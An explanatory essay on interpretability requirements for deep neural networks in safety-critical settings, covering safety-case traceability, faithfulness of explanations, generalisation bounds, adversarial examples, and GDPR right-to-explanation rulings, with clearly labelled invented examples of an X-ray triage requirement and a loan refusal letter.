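# Interpretability Requirements for Deep Neural Networks in Safety-Critical Uses

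## Deep neural networks and what it means to interpret one

A deep neural network is a function made of many layers of simple arithmetic units. Its numerical settings, called parameters or weights, come from training on data and determine everything it computes. Hospitals, carmakers and lenders use such networks for tasks where nobody has managed to write good rules by hand, such as finding a pedestrian in a camera image or a tumour in a scan. Anyone with access to a network's parameters can print them all, but can rarely tell from them what rule the network follows. This matters most in safety-critical uses, where a wrong output can cause death, injury or serious harm to a person's life or rights.

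### How a network computes and how training sets it

An image enters the network as a list of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel. A typical unit in the first layer multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant, and passes on the sum if it is positive or zero if it is not:

output = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

With inputs of 0.8 and 0.2, weights of 0.5 and −1.2, and a constant of 0.1, the unit passes on 0.26. If the second input rises to 0.6, the sum falls to −0.22 and the unit passes on 0. Each later layer does the same with the outputs of the layer before it. In a classifier, the last layer gives a score between 0 and 1, such as 0.9 for "tumour".

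Training sets a network's weights, which start at random values. Developers run examples labelled with the right answers through the network and measure the error with a formula called the loss. The training program uses calculus to find the direction in which a small change to each weight would reduce the loss, moves every weight slightly that way, and repeats this over many batches of examples. Each update is θ ← θ − η∇L(θ), where θ stands for all the parameters, L for the loss and η for the step size. Developers choose the examples, the arrangement of the layers and the loss, but they do not write down what a tumour looks like.

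Developers hold back some examples as test data, because a network can score well on its training examples and badly on others. The difference between the two error rates is the generalisation gap, and deep learning theory does not yet give a useful guarantee of its size. The data a network receives in use can also differ from the data used to train and test it. This is called distribution shift, and a good test score does not protect against it. In healthcare, for example, Jia, McDermid and colleagues (2021) point out in *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* that the patients at the hospital using a model can differ greatly from the patients whose records were used to train it.

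Reading a network's weights reveals little, partly because there are so many of them. A modern network may have hundreds of millions, as Borg (2019) notes in *Explainability First!*, a short paper on safety evidence for cars. The weights also have no fixed meaning. In the example above, a small change to the second weight alters the output when the sum is positive but has no effect when the unit passes on zero. The effect of a weight therefore depends on the image and on all the layers before it. Mittelstadt, in *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, describes models as millions of features in a web of dependent behaviours. This structure need not match the features a person would use to make the same decision. McDermid, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence explainability*, give the example of image noise that is too faint for a person to see but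 changes a model's classification.

### Which link breaks in the usual safety evidence

Engineers who build conventional safety-critical software write requirements, then a design, then code, and test the parts as they put them together. For example, a ventilator might be required to sound an alarm when airway pressure stays above 40 cmH₂O for two seconds. An assessor can trace the hazard, lung injury, to this requirement, to the few lines of code that compare the pressure with 40, and to tests that feed in 39, 40 and 41. According to Borg, carmakers arrive at such requirements by listing the hazards, judging how probable, acceptable and controllable each one is, looking for root causes, and writing safety requirements that reduce the risk. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Borg calls the complete set of links from requirement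 to code to test the "backbone evidence" of the safety case.

When a system learns its behaviour from data, a requirement can no longer be traced to the code that implements it. Jia and colleagues examined a network that predicts whether an intensive-care patient will be ready to come off a ventilator in the next hour. The safety requirement, put simply, is that the prediction should be timely. No line of code implements that. The code multiplies and adds, and much the same code could detect pneumonia. The behaviour lies in the weights, which were learned from patient records. Borg asks whether the requirement should then be traced to the call to a software library, the arrangement of layers, the weights, or particular training examples. He suspects that assessors will want several of these.

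Verification confirms that a system meets its specified requirements, and validation confirms that it serves its intended use. Jia and colleagues observe that machine learning often has no clear, pre-defined specification to check against. Teams use human performance as the standard instead, but clinicians differ from one another, vary over time, and may disagree about the best treatment.

Neural networks can still be tested, but each test proves less than it would for conventional software. For *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI* ("XAI" is short for explainable AI), Fresz, Göbels and colleagues (2024) interviewed 15 specialists in explanation methods and certification. One interviewee named two assumptions behind conventional testing. The "uniformity hypothesis" holds that a few well-chosen inputs can represent a whole class that the program treats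 alike, as 41 represents every higher pressure in the alarm. The "competent programmer hypothesis" holds that code from a competent programmer does not fail in completely unpredictable ways. Testers struggle to find which inputs a trained network treats alike, and no programmer wrote its decision process.

Ordinary software methods can still show that the program running the network is correct and gives the same output for the same input, and Jia and colleagues see no role for explanation methods there. An interpretability requirement applies to the link that ordinary methods can no longer establish, between the safety requirement and what training produced.

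### Interpretability, explanation, transparency, faithfulness

Interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand how a model produces its outputs. An explanation is a statement, picture or model given to someone as the reason for an output or behaviour. Transparency is the disclosure of information about a system, including its data, tests and limits, whether or not anyone understands its inner workings. Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what the model computes.

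Other writers define these terms differently, and a contract or standard that leaves them undefined invites dispute. *An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning* (Ward and Habli, 2020) uses "transparent" only for models whose actual workings a person can understand. Medical device regulators in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom use the broader sense in their joint principles, published in Britain as the MHRA's *Transparency for machine learning-enabled medical devices* (2024). According to the trade news site MedTech Dive, the regulators consider a device transparent to the degree that its makers clearly communicate appropriate information about it to the relevant people, and they use a separate term, "explainability", for a description of the logic behind an output.

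A system can be transparent without being interpretable. If a manufacturer publishes every weight of a network, together with its training data and test results, outsiders can recompute any output. In *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, Sheh and Monteath (2018) consider this extreme case, in which all weights and intermediate values are printed out. They conclude that for all but the most trivial problems, the printout is neither understandable nor efficient enough to be useful.

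An explanation can also be plausible but unfaithful. For example, a network might come to rely on a label printed in the corner of X-rays from the emergency department, where the sickest patients are. A separate program looks at each X-ray the network scores highly and writes "shadow in the lower left lung". The shadow is there, and a radiologist agrees that it matters, but it did not affect the score. Sheh and Monteath call this post-hoc rationalisation, because the information comes from outside the process that made the decision. They argue that many different explanations will fit any finite set of decisions, and only one matches the process that produced them. Someone reading an explanation may have no way to tell whether it is faithful. Sheh and Monteath accept rationalisation for a service robot that has to reassure its users, but reject it for correcting faults, predicting the behaviour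 of critical systems, and establishing accountability.

Partial understanding lies between these cases. Ward and Habli illustrate it with a system from the AI company DeepMind for diagnosing eye disease. One network turns a retinal scan into a map of tissue types, and a second uses the map to recommend a diagnosis and referral. Clinicians work in the same order, so they can follow the system's logic and check the map. Ward and Habli count this explanation as faithful by definition because it describes the system's own structure. That is true for the order of steps and what passes between them, but the explanation doesn't cover how either network gets from its input to its output. A requirement met at the level of the whole system should therefore specify that level.

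### Who asks, and what they must be able to do

Guidance from the University of York's Assuring Autonomy International Programme divides interpretability into why, what, when and for whom. Ward, in *Interpretability requirements*, starts with the purpose. One project may have to explain accidents afterwards for legal reasons, while another cannot tolerate any accident and so needs to predict what the model will do. McDermid and colleagues list eight groups with a stake in explanations, from insurers to courts, though five roles cover most safety-critical cases.

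The developer has to find faults and correct them before release. Ward says developers mainly need global explanations, which describe the model as a whole, with some local ones, which concern a single output, for unusual cases. Jia and colleagues, for example, trained two versions of their ventilator network, one with the records of patients who had to go back on the machine within 48 hours and one without. They then took a patient on whom the two versions disagreed and used a statistical method to find which training records had most influenced the wrong prediction. A developer can respond to that finding by changing the data.

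The certifier must decide whether the evidence covers the whole operating domain, the stated conditions under which the system is meant to work. Explanations help less with this decision than with development. The specialists whom Fresz and colleagues interviewed reported success in using them to find errors and biases during development, but expected them to supply at most a small part of the evidence for certification. Two noted that certifiers check whether a manufacturer's evidence fits the standard and assume that the evidence is correct, yet an explanation method can produce false evidence without anyone intending to deceive. The interviewees came from the researchers' own networks in three German-speaking countries, so the study records informed opinions but does not measure how common each view is.

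An operator has to accept or override an output, sometimes within seconds, and so needs a local explanation that arrives with the output. McDermid and colleagues reported in 2021 that one fast attribution method took a minute or two per example on a modest computer. That may be quick enough for a ward round, but it is too slow for a driver taking back control. The researchers doubt that explanations given during driving would help drivers, even if they arrived quickly.

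The person affected by a decision, such as a patient or a loan applicant, usually does not use the system but needs to understand that decision well enough to contest it, normally after it has been made. Technical methods meet only part of that need. McDermid and colleagues stress that these methods can show which inputs influenced the decision, but only the people who chose the data and the design can give reasons why that influence was acceptable.

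An accident investigator works backwards from a single harmful output and then asks where else the same error could happen. This requires a local explanation of the output, a global explanation of the model, and some account of how the training data led to the error. In Sheh and Monteath's example of a military system that mistakes a turtle for a weapon, investigators cannot tell from a picture of the responsible pixels which other objects are at risk of the same mistake. Someone must also have saved the input and the exact version of the model.

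### Making "explainable" testable

The requirement "The system shall be explainable" specifies none of this. *In Terms of Explainability* (2026) offers a better general form, which states the target group, the context and what must be explained. Filling in the form is harder. *Evaluating RE Practices for Explainability* (2026), which draws on work at the vehicle maker Daimler Truck, found that people writing such requirements in structured language were unsure how to make them measurable or verifiable.

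Obaidi, Droste and colleagues (2026), in *From Quality Properties to Practice*, drew up a guideline of ten properties from the literature, three interviews and a survey that 20 practitioners completed. The properties include verifiability, which means that objective criteria or tests exist, and completeness, which includes naming the actor, the trigger, the system's behaviour and the expected outcome. Their own tool produced a requirement to "provide in-app explanations" that would make a mathematics app easier to understand, but it did not specify which parts were hard to understand, when the explanations should appear, or how anyone would check the result. Because the ten properties concern wording, an unfaithful explanation could still satisfy a perfectly worded requirement. Ward and Habli address this by asking for the right method, including sufficient faithfulness, in the right context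 (time, setting and audience) and the right format. They treat faithfulness and audience satisfaction as separate things to evaluate.

Together, these sources support a requirement that specifies six things: who the explanation is for, when they need it, what question it answers, how to test whether it is faithful to the model, how to test whether it is useful, and what happens when something fails. The last comes from safety engineering, where a system has to stay safe when one of its parts does not work.

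The following example, including its numbers, is invented. A hospital group wants a network that marks chest X-rays for urgent reading. The network takes one frontal film of an adult and gives a score from 0 to 1. Films that score 0.7 or above move to the top of the radiologist's queue. A radiologist eventually reads every film. The developers trained the network on 180,000 films from two hospitals and tested it on 20,000 others from the same two. The group now wants to use it at a third hospital, where many films come from portable scanners at the bedside. The main hazard is that the network fails to mark a film showing a collapsed lung, and the film waits four hours in the ordinary queue. A lesser hazard is that too many false marks delay the reading of correctly marked films. On each marked film, the screen shades the areas with the highest attribution, a score for how much each part of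 the image contributed to the output.

| Entry | Requirement for the radiologist (invented) |
|---|---|
| Audience | The radiologist on duty, after one hour of training with the shading |
| Moment | Within two seconds of opening a marked film |
| Question answered | Which part of this film brought the score to 0.7 or above? |
| Test of faithfulness | On 1,000 marked test films, replacing the shaded area with matching tissue from a normal film brings the score below 0.7 in at least 90% of cases; replacing an unshaded area of equal size does so in at most 10%. In a copy of the network deliberately trained to rely on a corner label, the shading covers the label in at least 95% of films |
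| Test of use | Twenty radiologists from outside the project judge 200 marked films, half of them wrongly marked, with and without shading. With shading, they reject at least 10 percentage points more of the wrong marks and dismiss no more of the correct ones |
| On failure | If no shading appears in time, the screen shows "no explanation available", the film keeps its place and the software logs the event. If the shading fails either test, the hospital switches it off and the safety case may not rely on it |

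An explanation can pass one of the two tests and fail the other. Shading that always covers the lungs might please radiologists even though the score depends on a label, and shading that correctly marks scattered pixels might give them nothing to act on. Nearly all the specialists whom Fresz and colleagues interviewed doubted that anyone can truly measure explainability, at least without user studies. The sheet's tests avoid this problem by measuring two narrower things, one of them with users. A real team would still have to justify the thresholds of 90% and 10 points by deriving them from its hazard analysis.

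The other roles need their own sheets. A patient harmed by a delay might ask, weeks later, why the film waited, and the investigator would want the stored film, the score and the model version. The radiologist's sheet shows shading only on marked films, so it does not help with the main hazard, which is an unmarked urgent film that nobody has yet opened. The developer and the certifier therefore have the most pressing question, and their sheet has to address what the missed urgent films have in common and whether the portable scanners at the third hospital will produce more of them.

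## The guarantees that deep learning theory does not yet give

A rigorous theory of deep learning would let the hospital group settle its questions about missed films and portable scanners before buying the network. It would give a bound on the error rate for new inputs, a prediction of what a given training run will produce, and a limit on how badly the finished network can behave on any single input. Researchers have partial results on all three, but none is strong enough to support a safety case on its own.

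### A bound on error for new inputs

Statistical learning theory, the classical mathematics of learning from examples, puts a limit on the generalisation gap. EASA's *Concept Paper*, in which the European Union Aviation Safety Agency asks applicants for such limits, gives a standard version:

gap < √( (d · log(2N/d) + log(1/δ)) / N )

N is the number of training examples, and log is the natural logarithm. δ is the probability that the bound fails because the training examples were unrepresentative, so a δ of 0.01 means 99% confidence. The Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, d, measures the flexibility of the set of all functions the network could compute with different weights.

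More exactly, d is the size of the largest set of examples that the family can label in every possible way. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, use the example of mangoes, each plotted as a point by colour and softness and labelled good or bad. Straight lines can split three such points in every possible way, provided the points do not lie in a row, but no set of four points can be split in every way. So d is 3 for the family of straight lines. For neural networks, d grows with the number of weights.

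Suppose d is 1,000,000 and δ is 0.01. With 1,000,000 training examples, 2N/d is 2, its logarithm is about 0.69, and the bound is about 0.83, so a network with no training errors could still be wrong on 83% of new cases. With 100,000,000 examples the bound falls to about 0.23, and reaching 0.016 would take roughly 45 billion. Nearly all of the looseness comes from d, since the confidence term, log(1/0.01), is only 4.6.

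A test on held-out cases gives a far tighter bound. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent trials, the margin between the measured and the true error rate is √(log(2/δ)/(2n)), where n is the number of test cases. For 10,000 cases and the same 99% confidence, the margin is about 1.6 percentage points, so if the network gets 5% of the test cases wrong, its true error rate lies between about 3.4% and 6.6%. The formula does not include the number of weights, because the test concerns one finished network, while the classical bound has to hold for every network that training could have produced. If developers use the same 10,000 cases to choose the best of 100 candidate networks, the margin for the chosen one grows to about 2.2 points.

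Both calculations assume that cases in use come independently from the same source as the examples. Sterkenburg and colleagues call this a substantial assumption about the uniformity of nature. For the X-ray network, the 20,000 test films fix the overall error rate at the two original hospitals to within 1.2 points, but they put no limit on the error rate for films from portable scanners at the third. The margin is also wider for smaller groups of cases. The hazard analysis needs the share of films showing a collapsed lung that the network misses, and if the test set has 500 such films, it fixes that share only to within 7.3 points.

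### Why the classical bound fails for large networks

Because d describes the whole family, the classical bound is the same for every network of a given design trained on the same number of examples, whatever those examples contain. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, showed that no bound of this kind can explain why large networks work. They trained standard image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, then retrained the same designs with every label replaced by a random one. One network, with about 1.65 million weights, fitted all its training labels both times. On new photographs, it was right 85.75% of the time after training on the true labels and 9.78% after training on the random ones, which is no better than guessing. A larger network reproduced 95.2% of the random labels on about a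 million images from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes.

A bound that covers both versions of the CIFAR-10 network must allow for a gap of 90 points, so it cannot explain why the gap in the useful version is only about 14 points. The usual precautions against memorising, such as penalising large weights or training on randomly cropped copies of the images, explain little of the difference, because the network reached almost 86% test accuracy without them and about 89% with them.

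Researchers accept the experiment but still disagree about what it implies. One response was to look for a bound that depends on the trained network and is nonvacuous, meaning that it limits the error rate to less than 100%. In *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks with Many More Parameters than Training Data* (2017), Dziugaite and Roy trained networks on 55,000 examples to separate the handwritten digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. They then replaced each fixed weight with a small range of values, from which the network draws at random for each prediction. Their method, PAC-Bayes, gives a higher bound the further training moves the weights from a distribution chosen in advance. Their bounds on the error rate were between about 16% and 22%, while the measured error was about 3%. For a network trained on random labels, the bound exceeded 100%, as it should.

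*Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (Nagarajan and Kolter, 2019) describes an obstacle to the classical bound. That bound relies on uniform convergence, which means that for nearly every training sample, all the functions under consideration have a sample error close to their true error. Nagarajan and Kolter trained a network to distinguish points on two concentric spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.1, and it classified new points well. They then moved every training point straight across to the other sphere and changed its label to match. The network misclassified almost all the moved points, although they are just as typical a sample as the originals. A network produced by training can therefore have an error near 100% on a typical sample while its true error is small. A bound that relies on uniform convergence must allow for this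 gap, even if it considers only the networks that training is likely to find.

This is a constructed case, so it does not rule out a useful bound for a particular network on ordinary images, and researchers have since computed better ones. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, reports a result from 2022 that limits the error of a network with millions of weights on CIFAR-10 to 16.6%, with at least 95% probability. He also cites non-vacuous bounds for language models with billions of weights. The simplest formula of this type, written for an error rate, is:

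true error ≤ training error + √( (log(1/P) + log(1/δ)) / (2n) )

Here n is the number of training examples and P is the prior weight that the analyst gives to the network before seeing the data. If the analyst favours networks that fit into a short file, log(1/P) is about 0.69 times the length of the file in bits. For a network that has a million 32-bit weights and makes no errors on its 50,000 training examples, the formula gives an upper limit of about 1,500% on the error rate at 99% confidence, which is meaningless. If someone can compress the same network to 10,000 bits without adding errors, the limit falls to 26%.

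These bounds show that theory can give a non-trivial guarantee for a large network, but they are of little use to a certifier. The 16.6% bound is looser than the result of testing on 10,000 held-out photographs, and it depends on the same assumption about where future cases come from. EASA allows applicants to use a large separate test set because complexity-based bounds are often too large for neural networks. The newer bounds could help most where data are too scarce for developers to set any aside for testing.

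### Predicting what training will produce

Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, finds that researchers can predict little about neural networks in practice, even though the networks should be open to exact analysis. Mathematics and code specify them completely, and developers know everything that goes into a training run. Researchers can predict that more computing power will tend to improve performance, or that a model retrained on new data will forget some of what it learned before, but such predictions usually hold only in closely related settings. To answer most other questions, they have to train the network and observe the result.

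Inspecting one network may not reveal much about another trained the same way. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of an image classifier on ImageNet, changing only the random starting weights and the random order of the examples. The standard deviation in the copies' accuracy was 0.1 percentage points on the ordinary test and 2.4 points on pixelated versions of the images. The researchers found a similar pattern in networks that grade eye disease, whose results varied more on images from a type of camera that was absent from training.

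In these cases, many settings of the weights fit the training data and pass the test equally well, and which one the developer gets depends on chance. D'Amour and colleagues call this underspecification. It matters in procurement because a supplier may retrain a network on the same data, obtain the same test score, and deliver a product that behaves differently on a portable scanner. Evidence about one version's behaviour outside the test conditions does not carry over to a retrained version.

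Nguyen reports that differences in how programmers implement the same learning algorithm can change performance significantly. Theory has not removed this problem. A purchaser can ask for results from several retrained copies under the conditions that matter, which would show how much performance varies, but not why.

### A limit on worst-case behaviour

A network with a very low average error rate can still fail badly on an input that looks ordinary. Szegedy and colleagues showed this in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They took images that a network classified correctly and searched for the smallest change in pixel values that would make it give a wrong answer. In many cases a person could not see the change. For one network that classified handwritten digits, changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1, reduced accuracy to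 0%. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable to people, yet the network still classified 51% of them correctly. Other networks, including some trained on different data, often misclassified the altered images too, which are now known as adversarial examples.

The random noise shows why ordinary testing misses these inputs. They lie close to almost every normal image, but only in particular directions, so random sampling rarely finds them. A network could misclassify only 1% of 10,000 films and still have a harmful input right next to each of the 9,900 it classified correctly. Neither Hoeffding's inequality nor the bounds described above rule this out, because they apply only to cases drawn from the usual distribution.

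Adversarial examples remain a concern, and EASA wants developers to include them in their test cases. Formal verification can prove that no small change to a particular input will alter the output, but EASA considers these methods limited to local evaluations so far. Such a proof also covers only the changes specified in advance. Zhao (2026) points out in *From Approximation to Emergence* that a robustness guarantee may depend on a threat model (a statement of what an attacker can do) that natural distribution shift does not follow. For example, a proof might cover every change of up to 1% in the brightness of each pixel. An X-ray film taken at a slightly different angle changes many pixels by far more than that, so the proof would not apply, even though a radiologist would consider the two films equivalent.

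### The case that a theory is emerging

In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (April 2026), Simon, Kunin and 12 colleagues argue that this situation is temporary. They compare the work under way to the early development of physics and propose the name "learning mechanics". They accept that theory plays little part in everyday deep learning practice, but identify five bodies of work that they believe will grow together.

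Some simplified networks have exact solutions. One simplification removes the rule that turns negative sums into zero, so each layer only multiplies and adds. Theorists can then often calculate how the network learns step by step. It learns the strongest patterns in the data first, and ordinary networks behave similarly. Another simplification treats the output as a straight-line function of the weights near their starting values. It accurately predicts test error for networks whose weights stay near those values, but leaves out how ordinary networks develop new internal features as they learn.

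Other results assume that a layer has infinitely many units, which lets theorists describe the population of units without following each one. These results show that networks can learn in two ways, depending on how strongly the design scales down their output. The weights may barely change, leaving the internal features as they were, or they may change substantially, so that the features adapt to the data.

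The third body of work consists of regularities that researchers found by measurement. The best known are scaling laws, which describe how the test loss within one family of designs falls along a predictable curve as developers add computing power, data and weights. Researchers also found that when every update uses the full training set, the steepest curvature of the loss typically rises to about 2/η, where η is the step size in the update rule, and then stays there. Theorists can largely explain why it stays there, but Simon and colleagues say nobody can yet reliably predict from the data and the design how steeply the loss will fall along a scaling law.

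Hyperparameters, the settings that developers choose before training, have also become easier to predict. For instance, doubling the step size and the number of examples in each batch while halving the number of updates leaves the course of training nearly unchanged. If developers scale the weights suitably, they can find a good step size on a narrow network, which takes less compute to train, and use it on a much wider one.

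Finally, Simon and colleagues point to behaviour that different systems share. Two image generators with different designs can produce almost the same picture from the same random noise. The internal activity of large networks also becomes more similar as they improve, even when one network is trained on images and the other on text. But the degree of similarity depends on how it is measured, and it is still unclear in which settings this holds.

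These are substantial results, and several already save developers money. But Simon and colleagues seek accurate predictions of averages rather than rigorous limits on the worst case, and they mostly want to predict aggregate quantities such as the loss over a whole test set. The ideal gas law, which they use as a comparison, gives the pressure in a container but not the position of any molecule. Similarly, a perfect scaling law could predict that the X-ray network will misread 2% of films, but not which ones. One network might spread 200 errors evenly over 10,000 films, while another makes all 200 on films from portable scanners. The law would predict the same error rate for both, although the second is much more dangerous for patients too ill to leave their beds.

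Predicting a single output would require a description of what the network has learned about lungs, scanners and labels. Simon and colleagues think that a mechanics of learning will be too low-level to answer questions about meaning on its own, and they look to mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal computations, to help answer them. They hope that their theory will give this research firmer foundations and help governments regulate a technology that nobody can yet describe clearly. They argue that the successes worth explaining are recent and that experiments have become inexpensive, in reply to critics who say that decades of effort should have produced a theory by now. They concede that it will take considerable time for the theory to reach today's large language models.

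### The claim that existing theory is enough

Wilson, by contrast, argues that researchers have had the tools to explain generalisation for decades and that textbook writers overlooked them. A good learning method, he says, combines a very flexible family of functions with a mild preference for simple ones. His example is a polynomial of order 150 with a penalty that grows with each higher power. Like the networks of Zhang and colleagues, it can memorise pure noise and still learn real patterns, and it fits simple data with a simple curve. Wilson also uses a Gaussian process, a statistical method older than modern deep learning, to reproduce the experiments in which only some of the labels are random.

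Wilson treats double descent, another well-known puzzle, in the same way. In double descent, the test error falls as a network grows, then rises, and then falls again. He obtains this curve from a linear model. Jeffares and Van Der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, a paper from the same conference, question the value of such puzzles for a different reason. They argue that there is little evidence that many of them occur in real applications. If they are right, even a perfect explanation of double descent might not help anyone assess a medical device.

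Sterkenburg and colleagues challenge explanations of generalisation that appeal to simplicity. Classical theorems link good generalisation to the simplicity of a whole family of functions. Newer accounts use "simplicity" for a property of the individual network, such as small weights or a short description. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that no theorem connects these properties to generalisation, and that using the same word hides an assumption nobody has defended.

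This criticism goes too far when applied to Wilson's bounds, because the formula with P is a theorem and does give a tighter bound to an individual network with a short description. The criticism is stronger against the wider explanation. The analyst must choose the method of compression before seeing the data, and the bound is useful only if training then finds a network that fits the data and compresses well. The theorem does not explain why this happens so often with photographs or patient records. Wilson suggests that simple solutions take up more of the space of possible weights as networks grow. He cites an experiment in which researchers drew weights at random until they fit the data, and the resulting networks generalised about as well as trained ones. But he calls it an open question why larger networks favour simple solutions more strongly.

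The disagreement with Simon and colleagues is therefore narrower than the two papers' titles suggest. They accept that networks have a bias towards simple functions, but argue that only a close study of training will reveal how it arises. The random-draw experiment is evidence that the training procedure is not the whole explanation, but it does not show how a network's design and data make simple solutions so common.

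Wilson has the stronger case on the error rate for new inputs, since he can point to actual bounds, while Simon and colleagues offer mainly forecasts of averages. Their work is more useful for predicting what training will produce, because scaling laws and rules for the step size allow some prediction before an expensive run. A developer can work out Wilson's bound only afterwards, from the training error and the size of the compressed file. Neither programme limits what a network will do on its worst input, and neither can be used to determine which of 50 equally accurate copies will work with an unfamiliar scanner. To find that out, the hospital group needs films from the third hospital's own portable scanners, including enough that show a collapsed lung.

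## Legal duties to explain decisions about people

When an automated system affects whether someone gets a loan, a job or a benefit, or goes to prison, the law may require an organisation to explain the decision to that person. Legislators introduced such duties before there was a theory of deep learning. Unlike the hospital group's question about portable scanners, this duty concerns a single decision about one person, and an organisation can often meet it without knowing how its network works.

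### What the GDPR says

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018. It places duties on "controllers", the organisations that decide why and how to use personal data. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The preamble's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment with no human involved. A controller may still automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can at least demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

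Article 15(1)(h) adds a right to information. On request, the controller must disclose that it makes such decisions and give "meaningful information about the logic involved", as well as the decisions' significance and expected consequences for that person. Articles 13 and 14 require controllers to provide the same information without a request. None of these four articles uses the word "explanation". It appears only in recital 71, a paragraph of the preamble, which lists a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached" among the suitable safeguards.

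### The dispute over a right to explanation

In *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017) argued that negotiators deliberately kept a right to explanation out of the regulation's binding text. The European Parliament had wanted it there, but it remained only in a recital, which helps courts interpret a law but creates no right by itself. Wachter and colleagues also distinguished between explaining how a system works in general and explaining a particular decision. Articles 13 and 14 apply around the time the controller obtains the data, before there is any decision to explain, so "the logic involved" can only mean how the system works in general. Article 15 uses the same words, and they concluded that it requires no more.

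Selbst and Powles replied the same year in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*. They argued that the information must be meaningful to the person affected, who needs it to contest the decision and can ask for it under Article 15 after the decision. They also doubted the distinction between explaining a system and explaining a decision, because anyone who knows a fixed rule and its inputs can work out why it gave a particular result. That is true of a scorecard that adds up points, but it is less convincing for a deep neural network, where recomputing an output does not explain it.

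Two rulings of the Court of Justice of the European Union have since settled most of this. One, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case, decided who can be required to provide the information. A lender had refused OQ a loan after receiving a negative score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods. It withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets, and said that its customers made the decisions.

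If the Court had accepted that argument, OQ would have had nobody to ask for an explanation, because the lender generally does not know how a score came about and the agency, which does know, would not count as having decided anything. The Court therefore held that producing a score is itself an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was low. The law site Michalsons notes that the case then went back to that court, which had to decide whether German law permits such scoring. Under the ruling, a supplier cannot avoid Article 22 just by leaving the final step to a customer who nearly always follows the score, although the ruling sets no percentage at which reliance becomes strong.

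In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU decided what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone operator had refused an applicant, CK, a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and the score it sent her suggested very good credit. An expert appointed by a Vienna court wanted the company to disclose much more, including the mathematical formula, CK's value for each factor, and the scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and the six months after hers.

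The Court found "a genuine right to an explanation" in Article 15(1)(h), covering both how the mechanism works and the result it gave. The controller must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, concisely and intelligibly, so that the person can understand which data the mechanism used. Neither a complex formula alone nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough. Complexity does not excuse the controller from explaining. For a credit profile, the Court suggested that a national court could accept a statement of the extent to which different personal data would have changed the result.

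The words "actually applied" in effect legally require explanations to be faithful. Dun & Bradstreet's information indicated good credit, but the assessment used against CK apparently indicated poor credit. If the Vienna court confirms that difference, the company has to explain it.

A controller that wants to withhold information as a trade secret must give it to the supervisory authority or the court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person concerned may see. The CJEU ruled against an Austrian provision that generally denied access when it would compromise a business secret.

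Selbst and Powles were therefore correct that the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation of an individual decision after it is made. The Court used recital 71 to interpret Article 15, so it did not have to treat the recital as a source of rights. Wachter and her colleagues were correct that the right is narrow, since it applies only to decisions that fall under Article 22. In *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2017), two of them and Chris Russell proposed the kind of explanation that the Court later suggested could suffice.

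### One refusal, explained well and badly

In this invented example, a lender's network estimates the probability that an applicant will repay, and the lender automatically refuses anyone below 70%. The network has four inputs: monthly income, existing monthly repayments, payments missed in the past year, and months in the current job. An applicant for €8,000 scores 58%. The lender could send this letter:

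> We refused your application because our automated system estimated a 58% chance that you would repay, and we require 70%. The system learned from the records of past borrowers. It used four facts about you: your monthly income (€2,100), your existing loan repayments (€640 a month), the payments you missed in the past year (two) and your time in your current job (five months). With everything else unchanged, we would have approved the loan if your existing repayments had been €380 a month or less, or if you had missed no payments. A longer time in your job, up to five years, would not have changed the result. If any of these facts is wrong, or if you want a member of staff to review the decision, please reply to this letter.

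This explanation would probably satisfy the Court. It identifies the data, briefly describes the procedure, and states which changes would have reversed the result. The applicant can act on it, for example by showing that one of the loans was repaid in March. No one can be certain it would be enough, because national courts apply the standard to the facts.

The next letter would probably fail, although it discloses far more:

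> A neural network with four inputs, three hidden layers of 64 units and 8,705 parameters assessed your application. Its output is p = σ(w·h₃ + b), where h₃ is the output of the third hidden layer. We attach all the parameters. Your result was p = 0.58, and our threshold is 0.70.

Everything in this letter is true, and an expert could use the attachment to reproduce the score. But the letter does not tell the applicant which facts the network used or what would have changed the answer. A letter that referred only to "internal criteria" would also fail, because it would lack relevant information.

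The lender can write both letters without reading the network's parameters. An employee only has to copy a file for the second letter. For the first, the lender retrieves the applicant's four stored inputs and reruns the same network with one of them changed. Lowering the repayments from €640 to zero in steps of €10 takes 64 runs. The lender needs all of them because a network's score can rise and then fall again, so "€380 or less" is true only if every lower step also passes. Testing the missed payments takes two more runs, and testing each month in the job from six to 60 takes 55. The 121 runs would take seconds on an ordinary computer.

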